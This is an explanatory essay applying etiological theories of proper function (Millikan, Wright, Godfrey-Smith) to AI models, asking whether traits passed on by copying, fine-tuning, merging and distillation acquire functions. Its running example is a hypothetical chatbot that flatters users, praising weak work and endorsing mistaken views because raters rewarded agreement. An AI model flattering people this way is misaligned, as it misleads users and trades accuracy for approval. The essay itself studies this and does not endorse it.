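# Whether AI model traits copied by distillation, fine-tuning and market success acquire proper functions

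## What a trait needs in order to have a proper function

Etiological theories of function hold that what a thing is for depends on the history that explains why it exists. On these theories, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why there are hearts today. Philosophers have developed such theories since the 1970s, mostly with organs, animal behaviour and language in mind. The most detailed one comes from the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan, who used "proper function" to mean what a thing is supposed to do because of its history, whether or not it can do it now. Most etiological theories require copying, meaning that a thing with a function must descend, by some kind of reproduction, from earlier things that had the relevant effect.

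AI models also have ancestors, because companies copy models, train them further and train new models to imitate old ones. Companies decide what to keep partly by watching what users like. This raises the question of whether some traits of AI models have proper functions, including functions that no developer intended. A trait here is a recurring feature of a model's behaviour or internal workings that other models could lack.

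Take a chatbot that flatters its users. It praises weak essays and agrees with mistaken opinions. Earlier versions did the same, users gave those versions high ratings and went on paying for them, and the company built the present version out of them. Nobody at the company set out to make a flatterer. Is flattering something the chatbot is supposed to do, as a heart is supposed to pump, or is it just something the chatbot does? (Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when it costs accuracy. Agreeableness is a broader word for a model's tendency to side with or flatter its user.)

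### Purpose, causal role and usefulness

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Most people would call the pumping its function and the sound a by-product. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that makes no use of history, in which a part's function is whatever it does that contributes to some capacity of a larger system. To identify functions, one picks a capacity, such as the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, and breaks it down into simpler things that the parts do. That analysis includes the heart's pumping but not its sound.

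However, the result depends on which capacity one picks. A body can also reveal a faulty valve to a doctor with a stethoscope, and in an analysis of that capacity the heart's sound has a function too. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, note that only the investigator's interests make one capacity matter more than another. They add that a thing always performs its Cummins function, since the function is just a contribution it makes. A thing can also have a Cummins function without having a purpose. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of clouds, which function as rain makers in the cycle that keeps the soil moist.

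Flattery in a chatbot could easily have a Cummins function. If it raises ratings, it contributes to the product's capacity to keep customers. Researchers could establish this by studying only the current chatbot and its users, but that would not settle whether flattery has a proper function.

Usefulness also doesn't determine whether a trait has a proper function. A rock on a desk may function as a paperweight, but holding down papers is not what the rock is for. A can opener that can't open anything is useless, but its function is still to open cans. Any account of purpose must allow for things that cannot do what they are for, and Millikan's main objection to accounts based on present abilities is that they have no good way to do this.

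Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of the etiological alternative in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his formula is that the function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping sound meets only the first, since hearts are not there because they thump.

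The formula has two known defects. A heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a consequence, so the first part seems to rule out malfunction. The second part counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and continues because the current flows, so the formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity through. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for organisms means an adaptive consequence. The example is relevant to commercial products because they can also stay in place through a loop of their own effects.

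Later theorists mostly dropped the first part of the formula and replaced the loose "because" with selection. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, is the standard example. She defines an organ's function as what organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, counting help given to relatives) and so caused natural selection of the genes behind the organ. A language model has no genes, so this definition does not apply to it without changes. Millikan's definition applies more widely. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that she devised the notion to bring out analogies among organs, tools, customs, animal signals and pieces of language, and that she used the word "biological" in a broad or metaphorical sense.

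### Millikan's definition in outline

Millikan's very rough 1989 definition says that an item has F as a proper function only if it meets one of two conditions, and that meeting either is close to sufficient. An item has F as a direct proper function if it began as a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of the properties that were later copied, and if it exists because they performed F. An item has F as a derived proper function if it was produced by an earlier device that has F as its own proper function and normally gets F done by making such items.

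Some critics of historical definitions of function pointed out that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that this objection applies to analyses of what people have in mind when they use the word "function", whereas she offers a theoretical definition, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O. She accepts a consequence that many find implausible. If scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, pumping would not be the proper function of the double's heart, because the heart would have the wrong history. Likewise, if a chatbot arose by the same sort of accident and behaved exactly like one now on sale, its flattery would have no proper function.

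Millikan took "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and she denies that it carries any evaluation. A proper function sets a standard for what a thing is "supposed to" do, and the thing can fall short of it, but it doesn't follow that anyone should want the standard met. If flattery turned out to have a proper function, that would be no reason to let a chatbot flatter.

### What counts as a copy

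The full conditions are in Millikan's 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. Her word for copying is "reproduction", and she defines it for one item, B, in relation to an earlier one, A:

1. B has some definite properties in common with A.
2. A law in place explains why they share these properties. Such a law follows from the laws of nature together with the particular circumstances, for example the wiring of a photocopier.
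3. The law links a range of ways A could have been to matching ways for B to be, and the causation runs from A to B. Had A been different in the relevant respect, within that range, B would have been different in the same way.

A photocopied letter meets all three conditions. The copy has the same words as the original, the machine's workings explain why, and a different word in the original would have meant a different word in the copy. The machine copies the words and perhaps a coffee stain, but not the weight of the paper. Whether B is a reproduction of A therefore has to be settled property by property, and a new AI model might well reproduce one of its predecessor's traits while getting another from somewhere else.

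The third condition rules out similarities that don't come from copying. Two pans of water on the same stove boil at the same temperature, and a law explains why, but neither pan is a copy of the other, because salting one would not change the boiling point of the other. Likewise, two companies might each arrive at a flattering chatbot because people everywhere enjoy praise, and neither chatbot would be a reproduction of the other.

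The course handout *Meaning naturalised* (2019) summarises Millikan's view that mass-produced items are copies of their prototype, not of one another. A dent in the hundredth car off a production line does not reappear in the next one, whereas a change to the prototype would have appeared in both.

### Families of copies

Items have proper functions as members of what Millikan calls reproductively established families. A first-order family consists of items whose shared character comes from repeated copying of the same model or models. Genes form such families, as do the tokens of a word that speakers pick up from one another and screwdrivers copied from one pattern.

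A child's heart is not copied from its mother's, so a scar on her heart does not appear in the child's. Both hearts take their form from genes, and only the genes are copied. Millikan therefore adds higher-order families, whose members are alike because something with the function of producing such items produced them. Hearts form a higher-order family because genes of one family, whose function includes building hearts, built them in the usual way. A single device can also produce a higher-order family if one of its functions is to make later items match earlier ones. An animal's learning mechanism does this when it makes the animal repeat a movement that worked before.

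The definition is recursive because membership in a higher-order family depends on the functions of the producers, and those functions must ultimately come from a family whose members are direct copies of one another. A model's trait could therefore belong to a family either because it is copied from model to model or because a mechanism that already has the function of making models alike produces it anew in each one.

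### From copying to function

Copying is not enough for a function, since people copy useless things all the time. Suppose that an item belongs to a reproductively established family and has the family's typical character, C. On the 1984 definition it has F as a direct proper function if three further things are true:

1. Some of its ancestors performed F.
2. Partly because C helped to cause F in those ancestors, C correlated positively with F over a set of items that included the ancestors and also other things that lacked C.
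3. One legitimate explanation of why the item exists refers to that correlation. The correlation may have led directly to the copying of the item, or it may explain why the family spread.

The heart's pumping meets these conditions. Earlier hearts pumped blood, their structure caused the pumping, creatures without that structure did not circulate blood as well, and this difference helps to explain why there are hearts now. The heart's thumping sound fails only the third condition. Earlier hearts thumped, their structure caused the thumping, and things without the structure did not thump, but the link between hearts and thumping played no part in the spread of hearts. A chatbot's trait could fail in the same way. It might pass from version to version and have the same effect every time, even though the effect has nothing to do with why the trait is passed on.

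Millikan explains that without the mention of things that lack C, each stage of any cyclical process would qualify. Rain fills the rivers, the rivers feed the clouds, and the clouds bring rain again, so every stage helps to bring about its own recurrence. A correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones. Things with the trait must, at least in the intuitive picture, have had rivals that lacked it, and must have done better than those rivals because of what the trait caused.

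Philosophers disagree about how much rivalry between traits the theory should require. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, found that two theories shared one name and that Millikan's wording sometimes fit one and sometimes the other. The strong theory says that a trait has a function only if there was selection for it over alternatives. The weak theory requires only that the trait be hereditary and that its effect contributed to the fitness of its bearers' ancestors, and so to its own reproduction. A trait that never had a rival, because the necessary mutation never occurred, can therefore have a function only on the weak theory. Buller prefers the weak theory, under which many more traits have functions.

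The strong theory also requires the rivals to have faced the same environment. Buller observes that if one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor, the difference lies in the chairs rather than in the people's strength. The same problem can arise when comparing a popular flattering chatbot with an unpopular blunt one. If the first came free with every new phone and the second required a subscription, their difference in popularity shows little about flattery. And if every chatbot on the market had flattered from the beginning, flattery would have no function under the strong theory, however much users enjoyed it, but it still might under a weak theory adapted to products.

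Selection in the distant past may not determine present function either. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs natural selection shaped for flight, but their flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed versions of the theory on which only recent selection counts. For a product line that is replaced every few months, "recent" would presumably have to mean the last few versions.

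Two larger disagreements concern the conditions themselves. Philosophers dispute whether selection explains why a particular individual has a trait or only why the trait is common. Matthen takes up this question from Elliott Sober in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Justin Garson drops the requirement of reproduction and holds that mere survival within a population can give rise to functions.

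### Derived functions and malfunction

Much of what a chatbot produces is new. If it writes a compliment about a user's poem that no earlier chatbot has written, the compliment has no ancestors, so it cannot have a direct proper function as that specific compliment. It might still have a derived proper function, for which Millikan's stock example is the chameleon. The mechanism that rearranges a chameleon's pigments has the direct function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. This function is relational, so on a green leaf it becomes, for the moment, the function of making the skin green. The resulting pattern takes over the further function of hiding the animal from predators, even if, as Ryder and colleagues remark, no chameleon has ever displayed that pattern before.

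Roloff explains that a product inherits only the functions its producer performs by means of that product. For example, a honeybee's dance mechanism produces a dance that sends other bees towards nectar, and those bees bring the nectar in. A particular dance therefore has the derived functions of sending bees, say, southeast and of bringing in nectar.

Agreeableness has a similar structure. Suppose a mechanism inside a chatbot adjusts its replies to match the user's opinion, and has acquired the proper function of winning approval by doing so. If a user then announced a theory that nobody had held before and the chatbot endorsed it, the endorsement would have the derived function of winning that user's approval, even if it occurred only once. This depends on the mechanism already having its function. Roloff is explicit that a trait has no function of this kind on its first occurrence unless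 an already evolved mechanism produced it, and that a producer without a function cannot pass one on. So when a chatbot first happened to flatter a user, the flattery had no proper function unless something with a suitable function had produced it.

Human purposes offer a way around that limit. Millikan counts them among derived functions, along with the functions of artefacts that people make according to them. A developer who set out to build a model that flatters could therefore give flattery a function from the start. In the example no developer intended this, so flattery could get a function only through the history of copying and selection.

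Both kinds of function allow for malfunction, which is where proper functions differ most sharply from Cummins functions. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. It belongs to the family because the process that made it was close enough to the process that makes good ears, and Millikan deliberately leaves "close enough" vague. An item can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan allows that the typical distraction display, which some birds put on to draw a predator away from the nest, may fail to distract the predator even though that is its function. An item can also fail without being defective, because the circumstances that helped its ancestors are missing. If winning approval were the proper function of a chatbot's flattery, flattery that annoyed its user would fail to perform that function. Flattery addressed to an automated program, which cannot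 be pleased, would also fail, but through no defect of its own.

### How a language model gets its traits

Applying these definitions takes some knowledge of how developers make a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses in that calculation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The weights, the input and some deliberate randomness in choosing among likely continuations determine what the model writes.

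Pretraining comes first. The weights usually start as random numbers. The model predicts what comes next in a passage from an enormous collection of text, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including flattering letters.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights, typically on much less data. Developers might use several thousand examples of questions with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of following it with another question. Because fine-tuning modifies the old weights, the new model can keep much of the old one that nobody examined.

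Developers often then train the chatbot on human ratings. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot's weights so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. If these people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, such answers get higher scores, whether or not the instructions call for agreement.

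Millikan's conditions reduce to three questions about each process that shapes a model's traits or leads some models to outlast others.

The trait must be copied from an earlier model, which requires more than resemblance. It counts as copied only if a different trait in the earlier model would have produced a correspondingly different trait in the later one, or if a mechanism whose function is to make models alike produced the resemblance.

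Earlier instances of the trait must have had the effect proposed as its function. If the proposed function of flattery is to win approval, earlier versions of the model must have won approval by flattering, and more of it than rivals that didn't flatter.

An effect of a trait can be its direct proper function only if the effect helps explain why the trait was copied. A company may copy a flattering model because users liked the flattery, or because the model was cheap to run and happened to flatter. The later model could be exactly the same in both cases, but winning approval would be a direct proper function of its flattery only in the first.

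## Copied weights, fine-tuned descendants and retrained successors

A company can make a new model from an old one by copying its weights, by training those weights further, or by starting from random weights and reusing the old model's data and training methods. Any of these processes can produce a flattering chatbot, and its users might not be able to tell which one did. The difference matters for Millikan's definition because only some of the processes make the new model's flattery depend on the old model's.

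### One file on many servers

A popular chatbot has too many users for one computer, so the company loads the weights from a master file onto many servers. Each server's copy is a reproduction of the master file in Millikan's sense, because the loading software makes the numbers in the server's memory match those in the file, and a different number in the file would have produced a different number in memory.

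The running copies are usually reproduced from a common original rather than from one another, so a fault that changed a weight in one server's memory would not affect the others. If the company instead copied the weights to each new server from a neighbouring one, the changed weight would be copied too. In both cases, the copies belong to a single first-order family.

A harder problem is whether any ancestor of a model's next version ever flattered a user, since a trait gets a direct proper function from what its ancestors did. The running copies win users' approval, but they leave no descendants when the company shuts down their servers. The next version is made from the stored master file, which never interacts with users.

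The genes in a heart muscle cell help the heart to pump, but they die with the body, and a child gets its genes from an egg and a sperm. The genes in the fertilised egg that became the parent still contributed to pumping, through their copies in the heart. The weights in a master file can similarly gain approval through their copies on servers.

The philosopher David Hull's 1980 distinction between replicators and interactors fits both cases. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact, while an interactor interacts with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others (Godfrey-Smith 2000, *The Replicator in Retrospect*). Here the weights are the replicator and the running chatbot is the interactor.

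When the company copies a model, it copies the arrangement of weights that disposes the model to flatter. The weights produce each flattering reply afresh, so one reply is not a copy of another. If a user talks a chatbot into being blunt for one conversation, the next user's conversation does not start out blunt, just as a scar on a mother's heart does not appear on her child's.

Running the same weights on a thousand servers seems to make a thousand new things, since duplicates are still separate things, but one could count them all as one. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes a similar dispute in botany. A grove of quaking aspen can look like thousands of trees although they all grow from one root system, and some biologists count the whole grove as one individual. The biologist Daniel Janzen went further and counted all the dandelions that descend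 asexually from one fertilisation as a single scattered plant. On that view, loading the weights onto another server would be growth rather than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith objects that bacteria dividing without mutation would then not be reproducing either, although bacteria clearly evolve by natural selection. The same objection seems to apply to copied weights.

### Old weights plus a change

Fine-tuning adds a change to a model's existing weights. A toy model with two weights illustrates how this can affect individual traits. Its agreement weight of 0.9 makes it side strongly with any opinion the user expresses, and its length weight of 0.8 makes it give long answers to factual questions.

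The developers now fine-tune it on factual questions with short answers, for which the ideal length weight is 0.1. None of the examples contains an opinion, so training does not change the agreement weight. If each training step halves the distance between the length weight and its ideal value, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.45, then to 0.275, and is about 0.1007 after ten steps.

If the old agreement weight had been 0.3, the new one would have been 0.3 too, so the new model's agreeableness is a reproduction of the old model's. If the old length weight had been 0.4, the new one would have been about 0.1003, practically the same as before, so the new model's brevity comes from the training examples.

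If training had stopped after one step, the case would have been less clear. Starting values of 0.8 and 0.4 would have become 0.45 and 0.25, so half the original difference would have remained. After *n* steps, (1/2)ⁿ of the difference remains. Millikan's definition sets no minimum for the difference that must carry over, so there is no exact step at which the old trait stops being copied.

A trait can also come through fine-tuning unchanged and still fail Millikan's test. Suppose the developers add examples of users expressing opinions, and these examples favour an agreement weight of exactly 0.9. The weight is already 0.9, so it doesn't change, but if it had started at 0.3, training would have raised it to 0.9. The new model would therefore have been just as agreeable whatever the old one was like.

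Godfrey-Smith's definition of copying seems to give a different answer. In his 2000 paper, Y is a "replicate" of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way responsible for the similarity. In the toy model, the new 0.9 is carried over from the old model, so the old model was responsible for the similarity, even though the training data would have produced it anyway.

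This could easily happen with real chatbots, because each round of training on human ratings may produce flattery even in a model that had none. Developers could check by giving the same fine-tuning to a base model that does not flatter. If the resulting model flattered just as much, then on Millikan's test the trait would not count as copied from the earlier model.

Real networks are also less tidy than the toy example because each trait depends on many weights and each weight affects many traits. Training for brevity might therefore make a model more or less agreeable, even if none of the training examples involve opinions. So showing that a model was fine-tuned from another doesn't establish which of its traits it inherited.

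Fine-tuning may produce a new model or only alter the old one. Godfrey-Smith raises a similar doubt about prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind take on their shape. He considers prions a very dubious case of reproduction because the "offspring" protein already existed and only its folding changed. Fine-tuning also changes something that already exists, but developers normally work on a copy and keep the original, so the copying happens before training begins.

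Sometimes developers leave the copied weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can store and pass on separately. The two parts of the resulting model then have different ancestors. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar history in Pinot meunier, a grapevine that growers have propagated from cuttings for hundreds of years. A mutation in one of its three cell layers distinguishes it from Pinot noir. Each cutting carries all three layers, which continue as separate lines of cells. A cell from the mutated layer of a French vine is therefore more closely related to its counterpart in a New Zealand vine than to the cells beside it in the other layers.

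### Models with several parents

Developers can also merge models, most simply by averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. If the agreement weight is 0.9 in one parent and 0.3 in the other, it is 0.6 in the merged model. If the first parent's weight had been 0.7, the merged model's would have been 0.5. A change in either parent's weight changes the merged weight by half as much, so both parents are ancestors of the merged model's agreeableness, though neither determines it alone.

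On Godfrey-Smith's definition, a child is not a replicate of either parent, because neither is responsible for the overall similarity. He adds that the other parent is not just "surrounding machinery". But one parent can be wholly responsible for a part of the offspring, as a mother is for her child's mitochondria. Similarly, developers can merge two models by taking some layers from one and the remaining layers from the other, so each layer has a single parent.

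A merged model can have more than two parents, and so can a human child. *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?* (Piotrowska, 2017) discusses children with genes from a man and two women, one of whom donated only her mitochondria. Millikan's definition covers such cases because it applies to one property at a time. Under this definition, a merged model can get its flattery from one parent and its knowledge of chemistry from another.

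### Family trees of open models

Much of this copying happens in public, on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face and found that 21% were of fine-tuned models and another 16% were of models made by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. Models that had been adapted two or more times accounted for 7% of downloads.

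*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of descent on the site. It uses the public records of 1.86 million models to link each one to the parents its developers declared. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The original has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned models and the rest are quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. If a quantization rounds both 0.801 and 0.802 to 0.8, a difference that small in the parent makes no difference in the child.

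Laufer and colleagues then asked how closely related models resemble one another. They used each model's metadata, a short record of details such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They restricted this analysis to fine-tuning and compared the terms in pairs of records, giving more weight to rarer terms. Models in the same family had much more similar records than models paired at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

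Random copying errors would not produce this pattern, because they would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If a parent's record has 100 entries and ten of them change at random in each child, two siblings differ from each other in nearly twenty entries. If the same ten changes occur in every child, the siblings are identical but still differ from the parent in ten entries. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

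They found several such drifts. They compared licences in 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that about 15% differed, usually because a restrictive or commercial licence had changed to a more permissive one, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Descendants of multilingual models tended to list only English. The task changed in 23% of cases. A child's model card, the document that describes a model to its users, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

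That phrase is an example of similarity without copying. It seems to come from fine-tuning software that writes the card for developers. Two siblings can share the phrase because their developers used the same software, even though the parent's card never contained it. Changing one sibling's card would not change the other's. Inferring copying from the resemblance between siblings would therefore overestimate how much copying occurred.

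The study also measured what people wrote about the models, not the models' behavior or weights. It is strong evidence that developers build on one another's models over many generations, but it cannot show that agreeableness passes down these lineages. It also misses any descent that developers did not declare.

A model's weights can provide evidence of undeclared descent. Two networks that start from different random numbers normally end up with weights that do not match position by position, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If two models match closely across billions of weights, they almost certainly have a common origin.

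Such a comparison doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Piotrowska points out a similar weakness in paternity tests, which match a father's identical twin just as well as the father. Establishing the direction of descent requires other evidence, and Laufer and colleagues mention earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be higher up in their family trees.

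### Starting again from random weights

A company that wants a larger network, or one with a different design, often trains it from random initial weights and reuses none of the old model's weights. Laufer and colleagues therefore treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model as founders of separate families, even though they have the same maker and name.

The company will usually reuse much else. It may keep most of the text for pretraining, the collected human ratings and the written guidelines that describe how the chatbot should behave. It may also keep the training recipe, which specifies such things as the order of the training stages and the mixture of data. (It may use the old model's own outputs as training data as well, which is a form of distillation.)

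Suppose that version 1 of a model flatters its users and that version 2, trained from scratch with the same materials, does too. If an engineer had made version 1 blunt by altering its weights just before release, and the company had then built version 2 exactly as it did, version 2 would still have flattered its users. The two versions are alike because they have a common cause, so version 2's flattery is not a reproduction of version 1's.

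The imagined case assumes that nobody at the company reacts to version 1, but developers may use the old version as a standard for the new one. If users complain that a test release of version 2 is colder than version 1, the developers may adjust its training until the two feel alike. A blunter version 1 would then have led to a blunter version 2, and this could satisfy Millikan's conditions even though the developers copied no weights from version 1.

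But developers can also react against a trait. If version 1 is so blunt that customers leave, the company may train version 2 to be especially warm. Version 2's manner would then depend on version 1's without being a copy of it, because a blunter version 1 would lead to a warmer version 2.

Godfrey-Smith gives a reason for caution in cases like these. The more factors help to produce a similar successor, and the more points at which a difference could enter, the less the original is responsible for the similarity. Copying can still happen through an intermediate form. A young bird that learns its song from an adult stores the sound as a structure in its brain and later turns that structure back into sound, so a change at either stage can reach the next bird. A chatbot's manner that went from behaviour to written guidelines and back to behaviour would follow a similar route. But most culture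 spreads in more complicated ways, and Godfrey-Smith suspects that true replicators in human culture may be rare, or confined to unimportant cases involving photocopiers.

Evolution does not require faithful copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes organisms of two sizes. Those of size 0.75 have three offspring each, averaging 0.85 in size, and those of size 1 have four, averaging 0.9. The difference of 0.25 between parents shrinks to 0.05 between their offspring, yet selection for size still changes the population. A line of retrained models might likewise evolve even if each version were only slightly more like its predecessor than like rival models. That alone would not give its traits direct proper functions, which on Millikan's definition require earlier items to have determined the character of later ones.

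Retrained models can still qualify through a higher-order family if each version gets the trait from something whose function is to produce it. Engineers usually write guidelines and recipes by editing last year's document, so these are copied in the ordinary way. If the guidelines call for politeness, they have the function of making models polite, and the politeness of successive versions belongs to a higher-order family, much as hearts do.

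Flattery is harder to classify, because no guideline in the example requires it. Suppose it comes from ratings by people who preferred agreement. If the company keeps using these ratings because models trained on them win approval by flattering, the ratings might acquire the function of producing flatterers. Flattery would then belong to a higher-order family, even though nobody had asked for it and no weights had passed from one version to the next. If the company keeps using the ratings only because new ones are expensive, the ratings have no such function, and the flattery is a side effect of shared data.

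### Stricter accounts of reproduction

Some philosophers of biology set stricter conditions for reproduction than Millikan does. James Griesemer requires material overlap, meaning that parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent. Piotrowska quotes his slogan, "In politics you follow the money, in biology you follow the stuff". By this standard, a photocopy is not the offspring of the original page, because it contains none of the original's paper. Half of a cut page does contain that paper, so to exclude such cases Griesemer also requires the parent to give the offspring the capacity to develop into something that can itself reproduce.

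The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term "replicator" in the 1970s, defined it as anything of which copies are made. He did not require a copy to share matter with its original. He held that successful replicators last long as a type, multiply readily and are copied accurately. A weight file can do all three extremely well. Merging models by averaging their weights is different, because replicators do not blend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of Dawkins's view.

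Godfrey-Smith prefers a permissive account of reproduction that sorts reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own machinery. Collective reproducers, such as multicellular organisms, have parts that can reproduce largely by themselves. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, depend on something else to reproduce them. AI models are scaffolded reproducers, since engineers and computers copy them as an infected cell copies a virus.

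The accounts apply to the different cases as follows.

| Account | Exact copy | Fine-tuned model | Merge by averaging | Retrained successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan's first-order copying | Yes | For some traits | For some traits, from several parents | Only if developers match it to the old model |
| Replicator (Hull, Dawkins) | Yes | Yes, if most of the structure survives | No | No |
| Scaffolded reproducer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with several parents | Doubtful |
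| Griesemer's reproducer | No | No | No | No |

Griesemer's account excludes every case because copying a file moves no matter from the old model to the new one. A retrained successor goes through something like development, but it contains none of its predecessor's matter either.

Godfrey-Smith's main objection to the requirement concerns retroviruses such as HIV. The infected cell copies the virus's genetic sequence into its own DNA and later builds new viruses from it, so no part of a new virus was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses pass on small variations reliably and evolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replied that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the requirement, and that his own main concern was that parents cause their progeny. Even read strictly, the requirement does little to weaken the case for functions in models, because Griesemer's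 scheme has a separate place for copying, in which properties pass on without any parts, and Millikan's theory requires only copying.

The fact that people and computers do all the work of copying a model does not by itself rule out reproduction, since genes do not copy themselves either. The biologist Richard Lewontin, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, pointed out that a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes, using the old ones as patterns. Godfrey-Smith's definition requires that, given the machinery, the original is responsible for the likeness. Griesemer also makes room for outside help, and his *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2016) analyses life cycles in terms of "scaffolded" development.

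Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed a stricter rule that a true copy must come from a process whose function is to copy. Godfrey-Smith objects that the first copying mechanisms must have evolved from haphazard copying, so the rule threatens a regress if evolution needs replicators from the start. Exact copies of models would still satisfy the rule, because engineers designed file-copying commands to reproduce every number in a file, including the numbers behind traits that nobody has noticed.

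## Distillation as copying through outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers give the teacher many prompts, record its outputs, and adjust the student's weights until it produces much the same outputs. They never copy the teacher's weights into the student, which may have a different size and design. If the teacher flatters its users, the student may well do so too, but whether its flattery is a copy depends on how the training works.

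### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version of the formula with an adjustable "temperature", T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

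Here zᵢ is the score of option i and qᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

Suppose a user has shared a poem and the teacher has begun its reply with "Your poem is". To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three words can come next.

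| Teacher's scores | Temperature | "wonderful" | "fine" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Developers raise the temperature because the relative probabilities of unlikely options show how the teacher generalises, but at temperature 1 these probabilities can be too small to affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of an image classifier that will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

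The developers run the student on the same unfinished reply at the same temperature and compare its probabilities, q, with the teacher's, p. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy:

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

C is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Its slope with respect to each of the student's scores is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, so training raises a word's score when the student gives that word a lower probability than the teacher does, and lowers the score when the student gives it a higher one. If the student starts by giving each of the three words a probability of one third, C is about 1.10. Training raises the score of "wonderful" and lowers the other two until the probabilities reach 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where C is about 0.83. The developers then set the temperature back to 1, and the student outputs "wonderful" 87% of the time, as the teacher does.

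Now suppose the teacher had been less effusive and had given "fine" a score of 3, as in the last row of the table. The student's probability for "fine" started above the original teacher's target of 0.24, so the first training step lowered it. With the altered teacher, the target is 0.35, so the first step would have raised it. A difference in the teacher would have produced a matching difference in the student, as Millikan's copying condition requires.

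### Training on text and on graded attempts

Developers can also distil from the teacher's finished text, without seeing any probabilities. A single reply containing "wonderful" does not show that "fine" was the second most likely word. But if the teacher answered the same prompt a thousand times, "fine" would appear about 117 times with the original scores and about 265 times with the altered ones, and a student trained on those replies would learn the difference. With only one reply per prompt, a small change in the teacher might not alter a particular reply, and would show only across many similar prompts.

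In both of these methods the student is trained on text that the teacher wrote. In use it has to continue its own text, and one odd word can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training, where it makes more mistakes. On-policy distillation is meant to reduce these compounding errors, according to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026). The student generates a reply, and the developers score each token by taking the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it and subtracting the logarithm of the probability the student gives it.

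Suppose the student gives "fine" a probability of 0.40 and writes it. The original teacher gives it 0.12 at temperature 1, so the grade is about −1.2 and training makes the word less likely. The altered teacher gives it 0.27, so the grade is only about −0.4. The student again depends on the teacher in the right way, although it never reads anything the teacher has written.

Comparing the two models on every token in a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a compromise that compares them only on the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. It reports that the most widely adopted version evaluates only the token the student generated.

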